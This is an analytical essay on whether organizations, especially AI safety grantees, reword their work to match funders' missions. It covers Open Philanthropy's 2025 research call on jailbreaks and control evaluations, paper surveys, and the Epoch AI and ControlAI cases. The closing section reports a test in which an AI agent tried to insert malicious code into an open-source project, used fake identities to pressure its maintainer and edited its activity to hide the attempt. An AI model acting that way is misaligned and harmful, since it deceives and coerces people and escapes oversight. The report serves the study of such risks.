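Unspoken permission is easy to misread. Ramoglou and colleagues cite Sauder and Espeland's research on educational rankings, in which people who seemed to be enforcing the rankings thought them "too stupid to be taken seriously" and were surprised that others took them seriously. A grantee can make the opposite mistake and treat a program officer's silence as consent when the officer hasn't read the report. Even real consent may end when the officer leaves and a successor reads the original promise literally.

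### When buffering is defensible

A gap between the stated purpose and the actual work is easiest to defend when the person who decides on the grant knows what the work is. This was mostly true for the scientists who edited their abstracts in 2003, since NIH staff had often suggested the edits. The invented lab could tell the program officer that it planned its experiments before the call. If the officer still wants to fund them and has the authority to do so, the new first page deceives nobody at that stage. An officer without that authority would be helping the lab mislead the foundation's board.

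The public also has a claim to know what research its money funds. Kempner accepts that Congress may properly oversee federally funded research, but asks what happens when that oversight leads scientists to obscure what they study. Someone could legitimately ask how much the government spent on HIV prevention among sex workers, and the edits hid the answer from them as well as from the coalition.

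Someone competent also has to judge the research itself. The NIH could defend the grants on the 2003 list because it could review them on scientific merit. A lab can shield its work from a funder's passing themes and still find out that it is wrong, provided it submits its results to demanding outside experts. If it also chooses friendly reviewers and publishes little, it avoids criticism in general.

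Whether decoupling is defensible also depends on the kind of demand. Ramoglou and colleagues defend it only for practices that try to quantify an organization's work, not for commitments such as respect for people and the environment. By the same reasoning, a lab might shield its staff from a pointless quarterly scorecard, but it should not shield them from rules about consent in human experiments or reporting dangerous results.

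Staff should know before they join which promises the lab intends to keep. Telling them is a useful test of the arrangement, because a director who can't explain to a new graduate student why the lab's work differs from its stated mission probably can't justify the difference to the foundation either.

The protection should also have an end date. The invented lab might reasonably ask for eight years without interference, but at the start it could write down which results would make it stop after four and give the list to an outside scientist. Lynn counts buffering as dysfunctional when an organization keeps its internal order but loses touch with changes outside. People inside the lab may find it hard to tell whether this has happened or they are just being patient.

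Funding that is openly flexible can give researchers much of the same freedom. Lynn notes that endowments can help keep organizations from drifting from their goals, and a foundation can achieve some of this with a long grant that lets a lab change its plans. A lab offered such terms has much less excuse for hiding what it does.

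## When a statement made for funders begins to change the work

Rewording a proposal to protect a lab's research can end up changing that research, even though the director expects the new wording to have no effect on it. Recoupling is the process by which a policy first adopted for show comes to govern the work. It can begin when an organization hires people who take the policy seriously, when critics demand that the organization follow it, when the organization's reports require new routines, or when staff come to believe what they write.

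### New staff who take the policy seriously

*From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting procedure, but its officials kept allocating money informally and produced the procedure's paperwork for show. The older officials lacked the skills to do the paperwork, so the agency hired trained people. These newcomers thought the procedure was a good way to budget. As they gained influence, the agency began using it to allocate money.

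To make the show convincing, the officials had to bring in people who could have done the work for real. But this is one agency, in a country where ideas about government were changing anyway, so the procedure might eventually have been adopted without them.

Something similar could happen in the invented robustness lab without anyone planning it. One student who joins because the website mentions catastrophic risk may waste four years, but several such people could change the lab's work. If one of its eight members leaves each year, at random, and the website attracts every replacement, about half the staff after five years will have come for the stated mission. They could then push for the grid-control experiments that the director only wrote about.

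### Critics who hold an organization to its words

Outsiders can also use a statement against the organization that made it. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that lend to large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. Environmental groups had campaigned against four banks over the damage their loans did. Those four and six others launched the principles in June 2003, promising to assess and manage the social and environmental risks of the projects they financed. By September 2011 the standard had 70 members.

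One campaigner said that joining took little more than a press release. Some banks then avoided the rules by reclassifying loans as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles did not cover, or by inventing lower risk categories. One member bank was surprised to learn that it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment, according to an employee of another member.

Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews and coded more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks mostly wrote about how many of them had joined, while campaigners complained that membership changed little. From about 2007 the banks increasingly wrote about the campaigners' concern, whether banks were carrying out the principles, and promised training, new procedures and public reports. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment", because a bank that has publicly accepted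 a standard finds it hard to reject complaints that it falls short.

The campaigners had allies inside the banks. Several people described the principles as a Trojan horse that had brought sustainability specialists into banks that would not otherwise have employed them. One specialist said part of the job was bringing campaigners' demands into the bank, and recalled that bankers had first dismissed greater transparency as impossible but later accepted it. Some banks that chose not to adopt the principles said they feared the principles might "get out of control". These banks had an interest in justifying their decision, but no reason to make the standard look better than it was.

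This evidence shows a change in what banks said, and Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change inside individual banks. The documents came from organizations under pressure to sound committed, so the shift could be more rewording. The Trojan horse story appeared in only two of the documents, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from interviews, some with people whose own work it presents favorably.

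A bank that followed every rule might still not have protected any rivers. One campaign group complained that nobody knew whether a bank's decisions to finance 20 projects and turn down 66 others had improved any social or environmental outcome.

### Whether people come to believe what they write

Haack and colleagues suggest that belief helps turn talk into action. Employees who think their bank is responsible are uncomfortable when outsiders call it hypocritical, and they may change what they do to avoid embarrassment. This is plausible, but the study did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after. In the agency Tilcsik studied, the newcomers already favored the procedure, so it could be put into practice without changing the older officials' minds.

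Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, defend organizations that promise more than they yet do. Aspirational talk about corporate social responsibility (CSR) describes what managers hope the organization will become. They argue that a gap between words and action can stimulate improvement, even if the organization never fully lives up to its words. A company that could announce only what it had already achieved would have no public target it had yet to meet.

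The same three researchers are more cautious in *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2019). They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished what people do in saying something from the effect it has on listeners. A company commits itself by announcing a recycling policy, but whether anything gets recycled depends on how employees, customers and critics respond. Likewise, the invented lab's promise to study grid-control software is still a promise if everyone forgets it, but it affects the experiments only if somebody, perhaps a new student or the next program officer, brings it up.

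Some people write such statements deliberately to bind their own organizations. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive described public statements as a "commitment device", according to a summary from Emerald Publishing. People who produce these statements for a living probably want to believe that the statements matter, but the executive's account fits the bank specialists' stories.

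### Routines built for reports

A group that has to report figures every year needs someone to collect them, and may then find other uses for them. The best evidence comes from the Bay Area nonprofits whose strategic plans often began as a response to funders. Researchers returned to the 200 groups about a decade after the first interviews. Lee (2017) reports in *When Nonprofits Act Like Businesses, Transparency Improves* that more than 175 were still active. The team surveyed them online and examined their tax filings, websites and social media profiles.

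The groups that were early to adopt business-style management, such as audits, outside consultants and strategic planning, had become more open than the rest. They worked more with other organizations, asked the people they served for their views and published more about their results. According to emlyon's *'Upcycling' organizations*, an article based on a 2024 paper by Brandtner, Powell and Horvath, this surprised the researchers because these groups had been the most inward-looking in the early 2000s. Groups that already kept performance indicators for internal use could easily put them online. One executive recalled thinking, "We had the database. Why not put it on the web?"

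Some of this openness affected services. A senior center in San Francisco asked its clients for their opinion of it and heard that it seemed "kind of tired". It then recruited volunteers from a technology company to take clients sightseeing by rickshaw, and gave clients iPads to keep in touch with distant relatives. But even the most open groups would not share information about hiring, promotions and layoffs.

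Horvath explains why groups that disliked their funders' measures might still go beyond them. Most of the nonprofits believed in accountability but thought that standard figures, such as the number of people served, misrepresented their work. So they used the same tools in their own way, without adopting the funder's view of their work or hiding from the funder. Some designed measures around their own missions, hired independent analysts and published the results, whether good or bad. Others filled their tax forms with so much detail about the year's work that their accountants worried about legal liability.

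The follow-up is less useful for judging how often organizations start using plans they had left unused. Its published accounts compare early adopters of management practices with other groups, and many of the early adopters were already using their plans in 2005. The accounts don't cover what happened to the groups whose plans had sat unused. The survey's response rate was 63 percent, and open organizations may be more willing to answer surveys. Early adopters may also have had more money and staff, which would make both planning and publishing easier. Publishing more information about a program is also a smaller change than running a different program.

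### A school that enforced a neglected policy

Recoupling can also come from the top, and it can go badly. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had officially accepted accountability, the idea that teachers should be checked against common standards, but teachers ran their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began to enforce accountability, monitoring classrooms and expecting teachers to follow rules that had previously made little difference to their day.

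The teachers called the result "turmoil". They had built their routines around being left alone, and without those routines they no longer knew what to expect. They talked the problem over, came to blame the principal and organized against her. Hallett argues, according to *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020) on Mark Carrigan's blog, that a policy that looked rational on paper took on an irrational meaning through these everyday interactions.

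This fits Meyer and Rowan's view that loose connections between policy and practice prevent conflict. But the evidence comes from one school with one principal, and a more patient principal might have enforced the same policy with less trouble. The observer also left after two years and couldn't see whether the school eventually settled down.

According to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, when an organization starts to enforce a diversity policy it had long ignored, members of the dominant group may consider the changes unfair, while the people the policy was meant to help may find them inadequate. A hypothetical lab that suddenly enforced its quarterly rankings could also face opposition from both sides. Senior researchers would resent losing projects, and the students who came to work on catastrophic risk might think the lab had dropped too few.

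The policy that takes hold may also be a bad one, as the beneficiary count was for the aid office in Asia.

### Gaps that last

Other organizations make such statements for years without changing their work to match. In 2011, eight years after the launch of the Equator Principles, campaigners were still complaining that many banks did not comply. An organization can also start to take its statements less seriously, as the Bay Area youth center did when it went from working hard on its strategic plan to just updating the document.

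Symbolic adoption can even make real change less likely, because it satisfies the people who were asking for change. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied large American companies that announced plans to tie their chief executives' pay more closely to shareholders' interests. Companies often failed to carry out the plans, but investors still reacted well to the announcements, and the announcements deterred more substantial reforms. A foundation pleased with the invented lab's new first page may likewise stop asking about its experiments.

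King and Lenox (2000) examined Responsible Care, a program in which American chemical companies promised to improve their environmental performance but faced no explicit penalties if they didn't. They found no evidence that joining had made members improve faster. This counts against the view of Haack and colleagues, who think easy entry helped the Equator Principles by drawing in many banks that later felt bound to act, and who therefore suggest tolerating a period of empty talk. The evidence against easy entry is stronger than the evidence for it, because King and Lenox measured pollution, while the bank study measured language.

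### What seems to decide the outcome

No study has followed a large sample of organizations from an empty promise to its result, so the conditions below come from comparing a few very different cases.

| Condition that seems to favor real change | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The organization hires believers and they gain influence | Tilcsik's agency, interviews with bank staff | One detailed case and some self-interested accounts |
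| Critics keep checking and can impose a cost | The banks, with Responsible Care as a contrast | Plausible, but the bank study measured words |
| Staff share the ideal behind the demand | Horvath's nonprofits | Fairly good for reporting, untested for research topics |
| Reporting produces something staff can use | Early adopters in the Bay Area | An association in one region, with other possible causes |
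| A manager has the power and will to enforce the policy | Hallett's school | One case, in which the work changed but conflict followed |

Money probably belongs on the list too. A lab that wants to do the experiments it promised but can't afford the equipment will keep describing them, as the Bay Area support group did when it planned to hire someone and found that it couldn't.

Continued checking by critics may be the easiest condition for a foundation to supply. The campaigners had an unusual advantage because protests could halt a dam and make a bank lose the money it had lent. They also founded a network, BankTrack, to monitor the banks' lending. Few outsiders watch a research lab that closely, so its funder would have to do most of the checking.

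### Why one visit can't settle it

An early visitor to the agency Tilcsik studied would have found a textbook case of decoupling and could not have known that it was temporary. Surveys of whole fields have the same problem.

Suppose a foundation has added 20 grantees a year for ten years, and each takes exactly six years to bring its work into line with its stated mission. A survey at the end of the tenth year would show a gap between mission and work in the 120 newest grantees, or 60 percent of the 200, even though no gap lasts longer than six years. The survey would show the same percentage if 80 of the 200 had matched their missions from the start and the other 120 never would.

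The foundation could tell the two fields apart by going back four years later. In the first field, 80 of the 120 groups would have closed the gap between their mission and their work, and in the second none would have. If the foundation can't wait, it can sort the groups by the year they joined. In the first field, the groups that joined earlier match their missions and the newer ones don't, while in the second the year should make no difference.

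Comparing early and late grantees works only if they are otherwise alike, and they often aren't. The first banks to adopt the Equator Principles mostly had headquarters in Western Europe and North America, where their reputations were more exposed. If those banks complied better in 2011, it might be because they had had more time to change or because they had been under more pressure from the beginning. A later survey also leaves out groups that have closed. If those groups were less likely to keep their promises, leaving them out makes the record look better than it was.

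## Do AI safety groups reword existing projects?

Many AI safety groups write about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. So does the funder that supplies most of the field's philanthropic money. A grantee's documents could match the funder's for at least four reasons. The group may have reworded its existing work, or changed the work itself. The funder may have chosen the group because it already did suitable research. Or the group's staff may have worried about existential risk before the funder did, and would write the same thing for any funder.

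| Explanation | Work before the grant | Work after the grant | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Research described without existential risk | The same research | The new words appear around the time of the call |
| Redirection | Research on other questions | New questions, methods or use of staff time | Similar groups without the grant change less |
| Selection | Already close to what the funder wants | The same research, perhaps more of it | Rejected applicants' earlier work fits the call less well |
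| Earlier conviction | Chosen with existential risk in mind, as far as money allowed | The same, or closer to the group's own goals | Old statements about the risk, which the group repeats even when they cost it money |

These explanations can overlap. A funder that selects groups for their work will often pick people who already share its concerns. Selection also partly explains the hypothetical robustness lab's funding if the foundation would have funded the same experiments under their old description.

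You can't tell from a group's current website whether it reworded its existing projects, changed its research, or was already working on existential risk. Suppose 100 grantees all mention existential risk on their websites. Of these, 60 already wrote about it and did matching research, 20 added it to their websites without changing their research, and 20 changed both. Old copies of the websites would show that 40 groups had changed their wording, but you would have to compare their earlier and later experiments to find that 20 of those had also changed their research.

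### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

The best documentation covers what the funder wanted. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. It invited both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the topics. It first asked for a 300-word expression of interest, and encouraged people to send one even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

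Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to two situations that worried it. In one, AI systems about as capable as people develop goals that nobody gave them. In the other, systems become so much more capable than people that today's safety methods stop working.

That request makes rewording easy, since a lab with a finished research plan could write the connecting paragraph in an hour. But an applicant could also honestly explain how an experiment would help measure a danger they thought unlikely. Open Philanthropy itself called one of the failures it wanted to study "speculative", and said its reasons for expecting AIs to develop such goals were plausible but not conclusive.

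Qualifying for a grant was harder. In a companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the funder set eligibility criteria for the experiments themselves.

| Research area | What an eligible project had to do | A similar project that would probably fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's rules) | Find inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal | Confuse a model into making a harmful mistake |
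| Control evaluations | Have one team use an AI to attempt sabotage while another tries to get useful work from it safely | Test a monitoring tool that nobody is trying to beat |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | Test whether someone with full access to the model can recover the information | Show that the model no longer answers questions about the topic |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | Improve the worst behavior of a single model | Add a second model that filters the first one's answers |

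The invented lab would have had trouble meeting the jailbreak criterion. The lab studies models that fail on strange inputs, and Open Philanthropy excluded simple mistakes because it expected them to become rarer as models improved. In the earlier model of the lab's choice, such criteria lower p1, the chance of winning a grant by rewording alone. If p1 fell from 0.30 to 0.10 and nothing else changed, rewording would be worth at most 45 and redirecting 75. The lab would then do better to redirect its work even if the foundation never caught anyone.

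The criteria were also flexible. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there was no clear line between competent misbehavior and mistakes, listed many other features as merely nice to have, and expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas. A team that already studied jailbreaks in AI agents might have qualified without changing its plans, in which case the grant would be an example of selection.

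Dramatic language probably wouldn't have helped applicants much. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favorites, which mostly involved experiments on existing models. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Applicants would have had the most reason to write about human extinction in those three areas.

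All this is good evidence of what the funder wanted, but it doesn't show what applicants did. Open Philanthropy did say it had seen many researchers switch into safety research and do impactful work. But it gave no names or numbers in the call, and it was trying to attract more newcomers.

### What AI safety papers are about

Two surveys of published papers could give the impression that AI safety researchers mostly do ordinary machine learning under a more alarming name. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search finished in November 2023, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, such as agents that resist correction, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.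 The paper concludes that people work on AI safety for many different reasons, and that much of the field continues older engineering work on making technology safe.

Their search affected this result. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness to noise. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, which they acknowledge are important outlets for AI safety research.

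In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. They defined safety narrowly, as work on making highly capable AI systems understandable, secure and aligned with human intentions to prevent dangers such as misuse and loss of control. None of the 2,182 papers that fit this definition named Black communities in its title or abstract.

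| Main topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scheming and deception by AI | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (restraining AI that may work against its developers) | 2 | 0.1% |
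| Biological risks | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The first three topics account for 72 percent of the papers and the last four for 1.3 percent. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field justifies its work to the public by citing catastrophic risks that are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

Neither survey shows whether grantees reworded existing projects, because neither separates grantees from other researchers, many of whom may never have applied for a safety grant. If grantees wrote 200 of the 2,182 papers in Silva and Oduro's survey, they could have written between none and all 28 of the papers on the four rare topics, or up to 14 percent of their output.

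Neither survey compares papers with what their authors promised. Interpretability and red-teaming are common subjects in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which listed seven areas under model transparency and made jailbreaks one of its favorites. A grantee who publishes interpretability research may be doing exactly what the proposal said, though whether such work makes a catastrophe less likely is a separate question.

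The categories also hide some relevant work. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic, so a study of a model's internals for signs of scheming might count only as interpretability. Another 113 papers dealt with scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The survey covers only conference papers, while some groups publish much of their work as reports.

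Rewording could affect the count of safety papers. Silva and Oduro found that these rose from 0.5 percent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. They put general research on robustness in a separate class, so if the invented lab added a sentence about misaligned AI to an old kind of abstract, their program might move the paper from robustness to safety. Silva and Oduro checked the labels with a second model and reviewed a sample of disagreements by hand, but no one can tell from the title and abstract alone whether the abstract describes the research fairly. The growth in safety papers probably reflects a lot of new research, along with an unknown amount of rewording.

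### Evidence about the grantees themselves

A direct test would track grantees' work over time, as the study of the NIH edits did, and compare it with the work of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. None of the evidence below comes from such a study, though one may exist.

Coefficient Giving is well placed to run such a study because it holds dated proposals from groups it funded and groups it rejected. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Even a sample of 50 grantees and 50 narrowly rejected applicants would be enough to tell whether a tenth of grantees had changed their research or half had.

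For many recent grants, it is too early to tell whether the recipients reworded existing projects. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for research on making AI systems safer. The university's summary says the work could make AI agents "safer and more reliable" and refers to "an AI-integrated future". That summary is for the public, and the team may have described the work differently to the funder. Anyone could compare the team's papers from before and after the award, but a year into a two-year grant there may be few new ones.

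The evidence on selection is somewhat better, although it comes from another funder. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. If one applicant in 13 was already doing the research the institute wanted, it could have awarded all 60 grants without changing anyone's work. These figures show only that it had room to be selective, not whether the winners had the most suitable research or the best wording.

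Some groups have openly changed their actual work. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest groups, has largely left technical alignment research. However, a public announcement doesn't show whether a funder caused the change.

ControlAI, a British advocacy group, is a clearer case of money affecting what a group worked on. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that ControlAI started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". These were about the AI safety summit at Bletchley, the European Union's AI Act, and deepfakes. The group also talked about human extinction, but as one topic among many. After it raised money for a long-term campaign, it concentrated on extinction and superintelligence.

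By this account, ControlAI already feared extinction and used its new funding to work on that risk more directly. One commenter on Alfour's post thought the deepfakes campaign was misleading and suspected its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denies that it was misleading and points to the harm deepfakes do through fraud and sexual abuse. If the commenter is right, ControlAI presented its fear of extinction as a concern about deepfakes, which is the opposite of what critics suspect grantees of doing.

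Researchers may also convince themselves that their work serves the stated mission. Another commenter on Alfour's post thought that people who enjoy studying how neural networks work could easily tell themselves they do it to reduce existential risk. Such a person might write a sincere proposal for research they would have done anyway. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why asking researchers about their motives might not settle the question.

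The field's vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to funders. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, written by a researcher who has long worked on existential safety, describes someone saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. A study that treated every switch between these words as a response to funding would overestimate how often groups reword their projects for funders.

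The 2025 call made it easy for applicants to reword existing projects, but the evidence doesn't allow even a rough estimate of how many grantees did so.

### Epoch AI and the mission its supporters assumed

Outsiders can also credit a group with a mission it never claimed. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress. In its 2022 launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, it said it wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" (AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did) would develop. It expected this to help grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers plan. The mission statement didn't mention existential risk.

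Readers had some reason to assume it anyway. Epoch published the post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. The post described a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy, where one of Epoch's advisers worked. In its *2022 impact report*, Epoch said it had received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. The funder placed the grant in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Open Philanthropy also used the term "transformative AI", which was broad enough to cover both hopes and fears.

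A commenter on the launch post worried that publicity about ever-larger models could encourage companies to build them. Someone from Epoch replied that the team had at least three times dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic, but also thought that AI safety people had generally become too reluctant to discuss such things. Readers could have formed very different ideas of Epoch's priorities depending on which half of the reply they noticed.

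By 2025, some of Epoch's supporters felt misled. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch to build FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematical ability, and at first Epoch disclosed that OpenAI was paying only to contributors who asked. Four of Epoch's staff then left to found Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating people's jobs. One critic had thought of Epoch as a group that worked to reduce existential risk, but acknowledged that Epoch had explicitly said it was not one.

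In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described its mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. He wrote that the staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that Epoch itself was "decidedly neutral" on the question. It would continue with projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, provided their main purpose was to inform the public. Sevilla also called the handling of OpenAI's funding a mistake. Epoch's alumni had gone in both directions, including another co-founder who left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety group.

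Epoch's work matches what it said about itself fairly well. Before launching Epoch, its founders had published data on the computing power used to train more than 100 models, and Epoch still collects such data. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have chosen a team that was already doing the research it wanted.

Sevilla, Epoch's director, said in online discussions that getting evidence about AI's risks had been one reason for starting Epoch and was still a large motivation, but that the previous two years had made him more skeptical of those risks. A commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, and asked whether a group whose views change in the meantime should offer to return unspent donations. Donors who gave because of what the founders believed could reasonably ask this, although they also seem to have received the forecasts Epoch had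 promised.

Open Philanthropy was probably not misled. According to Sevilla, it funded Epoch mainly for evidence that informed its own thinking about AI, and two senior staff members had praised a paper for that reason. Sevilla also said Epoch had rejected topics the funder's staff suggested.

Some people with a stake in Epoch wanted its public message to differ from its purpose. They hoped it would gain influence first and speak publicly about AI risk later. Sevilla was uncomfortable with that plan and told them to expect the amount Epoch said about risk to stay about the same as it grew.

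The mismatch came partly from the funder's label for the grant and partly from people who judged Epoch by its backers, not from Epoch borrowing its funder's mission. Epoch contributed by raising money and recruiting among effective altruists without making its neutrality equally prominent. On its current About page, *Making sense of AI*, Epoch promises donors only that it will use their money to improve "our shared understanding of AI".

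The critic who had misjudged Epoch guessed that for every group this open about its motives, at least three others only pretend to care about existential risk. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that many safety staff at AI companies had entered the field because of that risk, and that it would be shocking if half of them weren't strongly motivated by it. Neither had a count, and the reply was about company employees, who don't depend on grants.

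### Milder words for officials

Some groups may understate their concern about existential risk. Alfour, who originated ControlAI's current strategy, accuses much of the AI safety community of this, saying that many policy groups worry about extinction but talk to officials about smaller problems to seem respectable. Experts had warned ControlAI that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation lay too far outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas people consider politically acceptable. Some recommended focusing on "current issues" instead.

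ControlAI decided to be blunt. Its strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies to prevent superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. Alfour reports that in just over a year the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. The head of CeSIA, which does similar work in France, called the result impressive.

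Rewording is a more serious charge against a policy group than against a lab, because what a policy group tells officials is much of its work. The scientists who removed sensitive words from their NIH abstracts in 2003 could carry on with the same research. But a policy group that promises its funder to warn officials about extinction and then talks only about deepfakes is engaging in policy-practice decoupling. If the group instead promises to win support for better safety testing and does so, it has kept its promise, whatever its staff privately fear.

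In its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity" by misaligned AI among the possible risks. Applicants had no reason to hide that concern from the funder, so the funder's language doesn't explain the reticence, and any softening was for other audiences.

No accused group seems to have answered as an organization in the discussion under Alfour's post. The closest thing to a reply is Sevilla's explanation that Epoch's managers chose not to talk publicly about AI risk because they disagreed with one another, expected such talk to alienate people who were skeptical of the risk, and didn't think the evidence was strong enough to write about. Worrying about alienating skeptics is close to what Alfour describes. But a divided organization isn't being evasive when it avoids taking a position, nor are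 researchers who stay quiet about something they think they can't yet support.

Individuals can have mixed views too. One commenter found the arguments for an AI catastrophe fairly convincing, but wondered whether that view was badly skewed because it sounds absurd to most people. The commenter also disliked the control over computers and private life that a complete halt to AI might require. Someone with these doubts could honestly describe the danger in mild terms.

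Other commenters questioned whether bluntness works as well as Alfour says. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. That number may not be remarkable, since 33 members signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots in the same month as Alfour's post. The commenter also searched for what five of the supporters had said about AI and found only one speech about superintelligence. That speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an evaluation group of the kind Alfour criticizes.

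The statement the lawmakers signed is also fairly cautious. A commenter on Alfour's post quotes it in full. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, but it doesn't say that the signatories share this concern. It says that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation. A lawmaker worried about national security could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

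Alfour replied that the post was meant to show that the experts were wrong to say politicians could not be told about extinction, not to report on ControlAI's impact. The signatures are good evidence that the experts were wrong, but they don't show that a group with a quieter message would have achieved less.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* is more favorable. It compares how quickly ControlAI recruited lawmakers with the results of eight other British campaigns, including one by Greenpeace. It concludes that further funding for the outreach is likely to be among the best uses of money for people who take the risk of extinction from superintelligence seriously. But the other campaigns were about different subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ControlAI's message from the effects of its topic or staff.

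People who agree about the danger of AI disagree about how to describe it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that extinction is the message least likely to move the public, and that people act on concrete harms close to home. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of a think tank that works to inform policymakers writes that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks, and acknowledges a personal stake. If that is true, either too few groups have told policymakers about extinction or policymakers have heard the message and remain unconvinced.

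A funder could investigate Alfour's charge by comparing a policy group's grant proposal with the slides it shows officials. If extinction appears only in the proposal, the group should be able to explain why. It might have a good reason, since a bank regulator can do something about AI-assisted fraud but very little about superintelligence.

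## Does AI safety work serve the risk it names?

In one version of the earlier example, the invented robustness lab kept its promise to build a test of whether AI models refuse disguised dangerous requests, but nobody knew whether a better score made a catastrophe less likely. Critics have raised the same doubt about much of AI safety research.

### The argument that research on existential risk turns into product safety

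In 2026 an essay on an effective altruism forum argued that research agendas written for superintelligence change when researchers apply them to today's models. Its author calls this the projection problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and research on preventing one deserves philanthropic money.
2. Nobody can experiment on superintelligence, so researchers test current models for the dangers they expect from it, such as deception and self-preservation.
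3. Current models lack the abilities these dangers require. They can't stay consistent when someone slightly rewords a prompt, let alone carry out a long deception, so the tests mostly show that a model can reason its way through a scenario.
4. What the research does achieve, through evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, is to make current models safer.
5. AI companies need that work in order to sell their products, so they would pay for it anyway.
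6. Researchers still describe it as work on existential risk, which brings attention and grants.

If this is right, donors who want to prevent a catastrophe are paying for product safety. That would be means-ends decoupling, although the author doesn't use the term and accepts that some safety research has had an impact.

The author adds that the work may backfire. If donors who worried about rogue self-driving cars paid to make today's cars safer, more people would buy today's cars. Likewise, safer AI models attract more customers, whose money pays for more capable models.

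The essay also separates AI that pursues its own goals against people from AI that simply fails to do what its developers wanted. Researchers often call both "misaligned". CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* likewise criticizes the use of the word for everything from ordinary errors to strategic attempts to get around oversight.

### What current models have done

An AI researcher gave an innocent explanation for this pattern in an online discussion. People who think alignment matters can't test long-term harm directly, so they test something similar on a small model and cite the long-term harm as their motivation. The researcher compared them to psychologists who set out to understand the mind and end up testing 20 undergraduates. This explains how people can keep using the language of existential risk without trying to mislead a funder. It doesn't show that their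 experiments tell us much about that risk.

The case for such experiments is stronger if current models already do some of what researchers fear from future ones, as some did in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

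In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

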